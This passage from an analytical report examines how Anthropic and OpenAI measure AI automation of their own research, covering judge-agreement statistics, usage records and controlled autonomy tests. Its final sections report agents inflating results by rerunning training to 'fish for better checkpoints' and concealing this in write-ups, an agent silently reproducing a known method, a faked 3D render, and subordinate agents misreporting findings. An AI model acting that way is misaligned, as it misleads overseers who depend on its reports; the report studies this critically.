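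Disagreement among employees also limits how well any judge could have scored, because when two people give different levels, a judge can match at most one of them. If both of Anthropic's figures are based on the same pairs, the best possible judge would match both people in the 35% of cases where they agree and one person in the other 65%, for a score of 67.5%. Claude's 59% is not far below that, so a stronger judge model would add little to the agreement rate, while clearer definitions of the levels might add a lot.

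OpenAI got the opposite result with the automated grader for GDPval, its test of models on professional work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, that grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Anthropic's judge, Claude, did 24 points better than Anthropic's employees. The two graders do different jobs, and some of Claude's advantage may be real, because an employee knows only part of an area while Claude can read messages from everyone who works in it.

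Employees' judgments are an imperfect measure. Anthropic thinks its researchers somewhat overestimated how much more they produce with AI. The number of people asked matters too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic conclusion that rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For the index, 40 random pairs of raters would give the 35% figure a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points, and 400 pairs would cut it to about five.

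### Luck, and the boundary that matters

Some matches happen by luck, especially when most ratings fall on one level. If Claude and the employees both assigned levels at random, with 9% of the work at AL2, 65% at AL3 and 26% at AL4 (roughly the spread that Anthropic reported for August), they would match about 50% of the time (0.09² + 0.65² + 0.26²). They would be more than one level apart only when one chose AL2 and the other AL4, which would happen less than 5% of the time. Luck alone would put them within one level of each other about 95% of the time, compared with the 97% that Anthropic observed.

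The assumption is doubtful, because two employees who used the levels in those proportions would match half the time by chance, and pairs of employees matched only 35% of the time. Unless the pairs rated unusually contentious work, employees must have spread their ratings more widely than Claude did. Chance would then explain less of Claude's score. The last column below assumes, again only for illustration, that employees put 5% of the work at AL1, 25% at AL2, 35% at AL3, 30% at AL4 and 5% at AL5.

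| Claude and employee | Observed | By luck, if employees use the levels as Claude does | By luck, if employees spread their ratings more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 59% | 50% | 33% |
| Within one level | 97% | 95% | 83% |

Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa is about 0.18 on the first assumption and 0.39 on the second, and even the higher value is modest. Calculating the actual value requires knowing how often employees chose each level.

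A more serious problem is that the headline figure depends entirely on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, so a disagreement of one level there changes it. If there were 100 equally weighted categories, Claude would put 26 at AL4 and 65 at AL3. Based on the agreement rates, employees would place 59 of the 100 at the same level as Claude and 38 one level away. If all 38 were categories that employees would move up from AL3, the employees' figure for AL4 would be 64%. If the 38 included all 26 AL4 categories, and employees would move each of those down, it would be close to zero.

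Both extremes are very unlikely, because disagreements usually run in both directions and partly cancel out. But even a moderate lean in one direction would change the share noticeably. If employees would have moved ten categories down from AL4 and two up to it, the share would be 18%. The overall agreement rates can't distinguish this case from one in which the errors balance. A table of the levels employees gave to the work Claude had put at AL3, and to the work it had put at AL4, could show which is right.

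### Claude as surveyor, researcher and judge

Claude drew up the list of tasks, gathered the evidence and assigned the levels, so it may have given itself too much credit. This could happen even without favoritism. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents that "flit through Slack chats" at Anthropic, so some of the messages about a piece of work may come from the agents that did it. If an agent posts that it found the cause of a failure, and the engineer who suggested where to look posts nothing, a reader of the channel will credit the agent.

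A judge that only reads about work can also miss problems that are visible only when the work is opened and inspected. The Center for AI Safety reports that GPT-5.5 produced a fake 3D render in its tests. Catching the fake required opening the project and examining the geometry, which a judge that can't reliably use the software won't do. Rating who led a task doesn't require judging the result so closely, but it does require knowing whether an engineer had to redo the work.

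The index could instead be too low if Claude tends to play down its own part and credit the person who made the request. An overestimate seems more likely, given how much agents write. Anthropic's best answer to this concern is the comparison with employees, who weren't working from Claude's evidence. That comparison would reveal a large, consistent bias, provided Anthropic examined the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

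Changing the judge could also distort the index. If a newer version of Claude rates the next reading and is slightly more generous at the AL4 boundary, the index will rise even if nobody works differently. Anthropic could guard against this by having each new judge rate the earlier months again from the same evidence.

Anthropic's other internal figures give the index only limited support, because several of them also depend on a Claude judge. For its essay *When AI builds itself*, the company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a research session off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. If Claude judges generally overrate Claude's work, these figures and the index would all be too high, and their agreement would be weak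 evidence that the index is accurate.

Anthropic used a firmer check in another study, of how people use its coding tool Claude Code. A model classified the work in each session from its transcript, and the researchers then compared its labels with automatic records, including whether the session had added any lines of code. Such records don't depend on anyone's opinion. They can't show who made the decisions, but researchers could use them to test parts of an AL4 rating, for instance by counting how often a person sent new instructions between the first request and the finished result.

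### Steering that leaves no record

People steer work in ways that are never written down, and their decisions about what not to do are especially easy to miss. For example, a researcher may rule out three bad experiments over lunch, then ask Claude to run the fourth. In the written record, this looks like a high-level request followed by a lot of independent work, so the judge is likely to rate Claude's autonomy too high.

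Written records can also exaggerate how much people contribute. An approval looks like supervision even if the person didn't read what they approved, and someone may put their own name on an analysis that an agent planned and wrote. These errors make the index too low, and they probably become more common as agents produce more than people can read.

Hidden steering is probably the larger problem for research, where much of the work is deciding what to try, while empty approvals are probably the larger problem for routine engineering. The comparison with employees is also a partial check on both problems, because employees know what they said aloud and what they approved without reading. If employees who disagreed with Claude mostly chose a lower level, hidden steering would be a good explanation. The check is weaker for empty approvals, because few people like to admit approving work they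 haven't read.

### A fixed list and a thinly documented past

The faster the mix of work changes, the more out of date the frozen list becomes. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's employees have turned to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. People still direct this monitoring, and it is barely on the July list. If it took up 30% of employees' work when the index reached 60%, Claude would be leading only 42% of their work (60% of the remaining 70%).

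Work that people have stopped doing causes the opposite error. If agents take over a routine check so fully that employees no longer spend any time on it, it belongs at AL5. But the judge would have little recent evidence about it and might leave it at AL4 or even AL3. The index could therefore be slow to show full autonomy, the development most readers would want to hear about first.

Before the index existed, a commenter on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made the broader objection that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This is a strong objection to reading the index as one continuous series over several years, but it goes too far for a comparison over six months, when much of the work will have stayed the same.

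The evidence for February is probably thinner than for August, and employees remember that month less well. If the judge treats missing evidence as a sign that AI did little, the February figure is too low and the rise since then looks steeper than it was. The judge could also interpret older messages in light of how people work now, which would make the February figure too high.

Neither error is likely to have created the rise. Even if Claude had led 5% of the work in February, the increase to August would still be 21 percentage points. Extrapolations are much more sensitive to such errors. At a constant rate of growth, reaching 26% in six months means doubling about every 1.3 months from a start of 1%, or about every 2.5 months from a start of 5%. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's view that, on Anthropic's data, AI research at the company could plausibly be close to fully automated by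 the end of 2027. Any such projection is also uncertain because the correct August figure could be 26%, 18% or something higher.

### Anthropic's interests, and what critics have said

Besides supporting its chief executive's case for slowing down, a high number could help Anthropic attract investors. Chan and Huamani reported in early November that the company was preparing to go public in what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and prospective investors would like to hear that Claude can do the work of expensive researchers. Anthropic also has reason to want a low number, because too high a number would invite questions about whether it still controls its own research. It has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July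 had already crossed it, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. A figure of 26% with nothing at AL5 suits a company that wants to look both advanced and in control.

Anthropic's interests are more likely to affect choices that have several defensible answers than to lead anyone to adjust the result. Those choices include how to word the levels, how much each category counts and when to publish. Outsiders can't tell whether the net effect raises or lowers the index, but the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised may eventually be able to.

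Elias Mercer has criticized how people interpret the index. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026), Mercer discussed an unnamed Anthropic contact's claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems would surpass human researchers within nine months. Patel said the contact had given no details of the model or evidence behind the claim. A day later, in EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), Mercer correctly explained that the figures describe AI's role in Anthropic's work and don't compare its performance with that of human researchers, since the automation levels don't measure quality.

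CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes a more general criticism in its report *When AI Builds AI*. It argues that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The index is more systematic than most such releases, but it is still voluntary, and Anthropic can decide not to publish the next reading. If companies publish only favorable results, the published series will mislead even if every figure in it is accurate.

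### What would make the figure stronger

Outside raters would help most. They should rate each task before seeing Claude's rating. If the 378 kinds of task counted equally, a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the outsiders' own AL4 share to within about seven percentage points. Adding extra cases from near the AL3 boundary would be better still, because a change of rating there moves the headline figure.

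METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn suggests terms on which this could work. METR had to accept redactions, but it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR accepts no payment for its work, as Chan and Huamani note, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Raters working on these terms could at least tell the public whether they had reached a similar percentage.

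If Anthropic published the list of tasks, with the weight and rating of each, readers could do some of the checking themselves. They could see whether the 26% consists mostly of debugging and data processing, recalculate it with other weights, and find out which categories had crossed into AL4 since February. Some task names would reveal unpublished research, but Anthropic could replace those with the names of broader groups.

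The index also needs a check that doesn't rely on written messages. A few dozen employees could keep a timed diary for a week, recording conversations, thinking time and time spent correcting Claude, and Anthropic could compare the diaries with its agents' reconstructions of the same week. This would show how much human steering the records miss, and in which kinds of work. One of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose is how researchers divide their time, and they want third parties as well as companies to track such measures. Diaries would have errors too, since people misjudge how they spend their days, but those errors would be different from Claude's.

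Finally, other developers could apply the same method. This would help because the automation index depends so much on interpretation, unlike computing power, which Wheatley quotes Anthropic describing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. If OpenAI or Google took part, it could exchange judges with Anthropic, so that Claude and the rival's model each rated a shared sample of evidence from both companies. An independent evaluator could hold the material so that neither company saw the other's research. If the models gave similar ratings to both companies' work, favoritism would become a much less likely explanation for the 26%.

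## Counting human interventions in code, agent sessions and delegated tasks

Usage records are more concrete than an automation level, which is a judgment about a whole kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from their usage records, and Anthropic has also asked its staff how much of their work they can hand over. Several of the results sound far more dramatic than 26%, largely because they measure smaller pieces of work.

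### Who wrote the code

Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The true share for May is probably higher, because Anthropic's system for tracing authorship has gaps and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

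Claude can write all the code for a task that an engineer directs closely, so a count of lines doesn't measure how much the engineer directed the work. It also leaves out research that leads to a decision but no code, such as dropping an experiment.

Authorship also doesn't show how closely anyone checked the code, and AI is taking over some of that checking too. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed.

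A share can also be high because of what the total leaves out. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports on a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI and three universities. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) that OpenAI employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT. That figure shows which of the two products employees use, and the total excludes work they do themselves.

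### How long an agent works before someone steps in

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compares 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. It measures the longest chain of actions, such as editing a file or running a command, that Claude took in each transcript without human input. The average rose from 9.8 actions to 21.2. The number of messages people sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though Anthropic estimated that the tasks had become harder.

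Some of that increase may have come from the staff rather than the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, while an expert's set off twelve. Employees who got better at writing instructions would therefore have lengthened the chains without any improvement in Claude. But chain length is also related to autonomy. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

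Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured time instead of actions, recording how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The data cover everyone who used Claude Code interactively, so most of these users were probably not building AI models.

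The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two partial explanations, neither involving a change in what Claude could do: the number of users doubled, and people returning from the holidays swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

Anthropic puts more weight on how steadily the turns had lengthened before that. If better models were the only cause, run times should have jumped with each release, and they didn't. The company concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The steady increase is reasonable evidence that habits and trust matter, but it isn't conclusive. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so run times could rise gradually even after a jump in ability.

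Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is much longer than 45 minutes, but METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same work in far less time. Anthropic acknowledges the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's internal data are better evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That combination would be surprising if people had already been giving Claude as much freedom as it could handle, though better models could explain both changes. If there was an overhang, some of the rise in the automation index between February and August 2026 may have come from employees catching up with what Claude could already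 do.

The February study also shows that whether experienced users intervene more or less than new ones depends on whether one counts interruptions or approvals. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the more experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer ones. Someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and stop the agent when it occurs.

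People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32%), but in 7% of cases people had enough help to continue alone. Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. A count of interruptions leaves out these stops, even when the person then makes the session's most important decision.

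### When a session counts as a success

Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on open-ended tasks for May 2026, based on its own employees' Claude Code sessions. It sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections.

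The success rate depends heavily on how strictly a judge defines success. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic looked separately at people in software-related occupations and at sessions that changed code. About 89% of those sessions were at least partly successful, but only 34% met the strictest standard, which required full success and hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to the code). These were customers' sessions, so the rates aren't a correction to the 76%.

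The judge can also miss failures. If Claude misreads a chart and the engineer doesn't notice, nobody corrects it and the session may well pass. The engineer may not find the mistake until a week after the session. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that it can't observe whether people use or discard what they produced.

People also choose which problems to give Claude. An engineer may stop giving it a kind of bug it has twice failed to fix, which raises the success rate, or may come to trust it more and try something much harder, which lowers the rate. Anthropic warns that such changes in workload can move the figures in the short term. These changes probably don't explain all of a 50-point rise in six months, especially since Anthropic says the rate at which staff correct or take over from Claude had been falling for a year.

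### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI counts interventions in whole research tasks. For its September 2026 report, an AI agent reviewed records of work researchers had delegated, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This makes the results more trustworthy but probably leaves out much of the vaguest research, where it is hard to tell whether an agent has succeeded.

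This report announced the "automated research intern", although more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The two are compatible because the "intern" works under human direction. But interventions become more common as tasks get more complex, so when the "intern" completes a task of several days, it has probably needed help.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published these figures just as its chief scientist was calling on AI companies to slow down. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, had both a policy argument and a product that rapid automation would support.

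In November, OpenAI published new estimates with an updated method. The estimates count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

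These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrongly turns the second figure into a 75% failure rate, since the other 75% also includes any tasks that agents completed with some help.

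With differences this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, agents would succeed at 52% of them. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would be 68%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure the agents' progress alone. A shift toward harder tasks would have lowered the average and hidden some of that progress.

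Agent activity has also grown. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. Assuming eight-hour workdays, that is about 46 hours of agent time a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. Agents accounted for about 85% of combined human and agent hours, close to the 86% at Anthropic in August. Neither percentage measures how much of that time was useful.

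OpenAI also has simple evidence that doesn't require a judge model. Its researchers have been posting less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents seem to have taken over much of the help that colleagues used to give each other, which counting interventions in individual tasks wouldn't show.

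Such a count would also not show where ideas come from. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. An agent that suggests one valuable idea in a session full of corrections fails by OpenAI's measure, but it may have contributed more than an agent that monitored a training run perfectly.

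### What employees say they can hand over

Staff can report things that logs don't record, such as which tasks they would never give to an agent. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents reported using Claude in about 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

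In the interviews, people said they delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or low-stakes. They kept for themselves high-level planning and decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organization. Many expected that boundary to keep moving.

The survey has weaknesses. About half the respondents answered a general invitation on Slack, and the rest were the 31% who replied to direct messages, so people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked for respondents' names, and employees of an AI company may not want to be on record as finding its product useless. Some answer options were bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone who can delegate none of their work falls in the same band as someone who can delegate a fifth of it.

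Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently. Anthropic notes that some may have meant work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. On the automation scale, the first would be AL5 and the second AL4.

The survey seems to conflict with the index. If just over half of the respondents chose the lowest band, a large minority thought they could already fully delegate more than 20% of their work in August 2025. Yet in Anthropic's index, less than 1% of the work was at AL4 or above in February 2026, when the models were better. The February figure may be too low, or employees may have delegated less than they said they could. Another possible explanation is that an engineer might hand over a quarter of the jobs in every category while directing the rest closely, in which case no category would reach AL4.

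Some interviewees worried that they would lose the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. If they do, interventions could fall because people no longer notice mistakes. In OpenAI's staff survey, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. This doesn't settle how much people delegate, because they might value an agent that highly even if they had to correct it all day.

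### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code authorship, Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines merged into production code | More than 80% by Claude | Who decided what to build, and who checked it |
| Consecutive actions, Anthropic, February to August 2025 | Longest chain without human input in each session | 9.8 to 21.2 | How hard or useful the actions were |
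| Run time, Anthropic, September 2025 to January 2026 | Longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns | Under 25 to over 45 minutes | Ordinary turns, and how fast the agent works |
| Session success, Anthropic, May 2026 | Open-ended sessions that needed no corrections | 76% | Mistakes nobody noticed, and problems nobody gave to Claude |
| Full delegation, Anthropic, August 2025 | Work that staff say they can hand over | 0–20% for more than half of respondents | What they actually hand over |
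| Unaided task success, EconoTimes on OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated tasks of four to eight human hours | 35% | Work that researchers kept, and changes in what they delegate |
| Automation index, Anthropic, August 2026 | Usual practice in each kind of work | 26% led by Claude, none autonomous | Variation within each kind of work |

### How 80%, 76%, 26% and zero can all be true

According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time, so a task that takes up more of people's time counts for more, even if it produces little code.

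A hypothetical team spends 100 hours a week building models. Repairing data pipelines and rerunning evaluations takes 26 of those hours, and the engineers usually give Claude the whole job and check the result. They spend 34 hours on experiment code and 32 on interpreting results, directing Claude step by step in both. They spend the remaining 8 hours choosing experiments, with only modest help from AI. Claude leads 26% of this team's work, but none of it is autonomous because an engineer approves every repair.

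During the same week, the team merges 10,000 lines of code, of which Claude wrote 8,200. Many of those lines are experiment code that Claude wrote under close direction, so they increase its share of the code but not the share of work it leads. The engineers also hold 50 open-ended sessions with Claude, and 38 (76%) end without a correction.

A success rate that high is compatible with so much close direction because one task can take several sessions. Say the team's new model has become worse at answering questions about long documents. An engineer asks Claude to check whether the test is faulty, and Claude finds that it isn't. The engineer then suspects the training data and has Claude train two small models on different mixtures, which rules that out as well. In a third session, Claude examines a recent code change that the engineer has picked out and finds the fault. Claude needed no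 corrections in any of the three sessions, but the engineer decided where to look each time, so the investigation as a whole is at AL3.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each session has a 76% chance of ending without a correction, and the sessions are independent, a four-session task will finish without a correction about a third of the time.

In the real sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Those users were mostly customers, and Anthropic's own researchers may delegate more, but the split is consistent with Claude writing most of Anthropic's code and leading a much smaller share of its work.

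The four figures can also change separately. If the imaginary team gave Claude the whole job of interpreting results and only checked its conclusions, the share of work that Claude leads would rise from 26% to 58%, but its share of the code might not change.

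## Controlled tests of research without human help

In a controlled test, researchers set a task in advance and leave the model to work on it. This gives a clearer view of what the model can do alone than usage records, which cover only the work that people chose to delegate, usually with someone nearby to step in. The tasks tried so far range from speeding up a program to answering a research question that has no agreed method or automatic score. Models far outperform skilled people on the most tightly specified tasks but still fail on the most open ones.

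### Making training code run faster

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

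This kind of task suits a model well because every attempt can be scored by how fast the code runs. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, so it doesn't need to know beforehand which ideas are promising.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean the company can train its real models 52 times faster. If a program spends three-quarters of its time waiting for data, removing the wait makes it four times as fast, but engineers will already have removed such delays from the code behind an expensive training run. It is more informative to compare successive models on the same program. The comparison with people is useful too, though it covers only the first few hours of human effort and doesn't show how far an expert would get in a month.

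Other organizations have had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, including training models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

### A given problem and a free choice of method

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents had to find their own method. They worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

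The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. The bottom of the gap is the weak supervisor's own performance, *w*. The top is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, *c*. If the strong model reaches *s* after training under the weak supervisor, then

share recovered = (s − w) / (c − w).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, recovering 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% brings it to 79.4%. In Anthropic's project, two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

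The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, designing every experiment to test them, and sharing what they found. But they also had far more time than the researchers. Two people working 40 hours each would have put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents had better ideas per hour. A company can, however, use agents to run a very long search for about $22.50 an hour.

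People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One plausible reason is that 800 hours of testing ideas against a single score will turn up methods that happen to suit the particular models and data in the experiment. A researcher who cared about the wider question might have checked for this.

Anthropic describes the project as open-ended research, while Kirgis and colleagues class it among tasks that a program can score. Both descriptions fit, because the agents could choose their method but did not have to decide what would count as an answer.

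### Picking the next step

Research also involves many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on these decisions using the 129 moments, mentioned earlier, when one of its researchers had taken an investigation on a detour. The models were given only what had happened up to that point and suggested a next step, which a Claude judge compared with the researcher's. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

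The selection of moments favors the models because Anthropic picked cases in which it already knew that the researcher's choice could be improved. A model could often win by suggesting any sensible alternative. The company acknowledges this and presents the researcher's choice as a baseline for comparing models with each other. It also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

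Neither percentage shows how Claude would do over a whole investigation, because that depends on how often researchers go wrong. The following estimates assume that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and that every moment is one of these two kinds. If researchers make a strong move nine times out of ten, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 24% of the time. The judge would prefer it more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' moves were detours, which is unlikely for professional researchers. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, particularly if it could tell when a session was going wrong, but the test didn't measure that.

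The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, but with only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The second set of moments also gives some evidence that the judge wasn't simply biased toward Claude's suggestions, since a biased judge would have favored them there too.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether a model could take a machine learning idea from conception to a working result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, and beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent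 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI training.

Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying existing techniques. Sol's method also slowed training considerably, so the ordinary method could have done more training in the same time. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

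Both agents nonetheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

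Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating or some kind of confusion. Either way, the write-ups described the methods in convincing detail, so a supervisor would have had to examine the runs to discover that the methods didn't work. That takes much more time than reading and approving a summary.

The test compared the agents with a human success, which is a higher standard than the typical human attempt. People published SDPO because it worked, and most research ideas don't. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet might also have fallen far short of it. The test involved only one invention, and Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research and development.

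A follow-up makes a lack of ideas a less likely explanation for the result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI separately gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, so the agents had trouble making a good idea work even when they didn't have to come up with it.

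### Answering an unpublished research question

Kirgis and colleagues also removed the automatic score. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives a different kind of data than expected.

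The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credit, and web access. Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, including one that kept crashing four rented GPU machines. People stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The group had predicted the quality of the research more accurately, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

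The agents' early ideas were reasonable and reminded both sets of authors of their own first approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then concluded that no signal inside the model could reveal the change in data, because the few it had tried didn't. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

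Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviews included many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

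That unspent money weakens the objection that the agents had too little time. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power, but the agents weren't short of resources when they made their worst decisions. The team also repeated the task about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case the first setup had held the agents back. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days and otherwise made most of the same mistakes.

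Other objections are harder to answer. The test covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward weak negative results. The paper discloses that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team has published the reviews and many of the logs, so others can check its interpretation of what went wrong.

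Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to inflate results. Subordinate agents misreported findings in five cases, but the agent in charge caught all of them. The difference may come from the tasks, since a lucky run could raise the score in InnovationEval but would help a paper under review much less.

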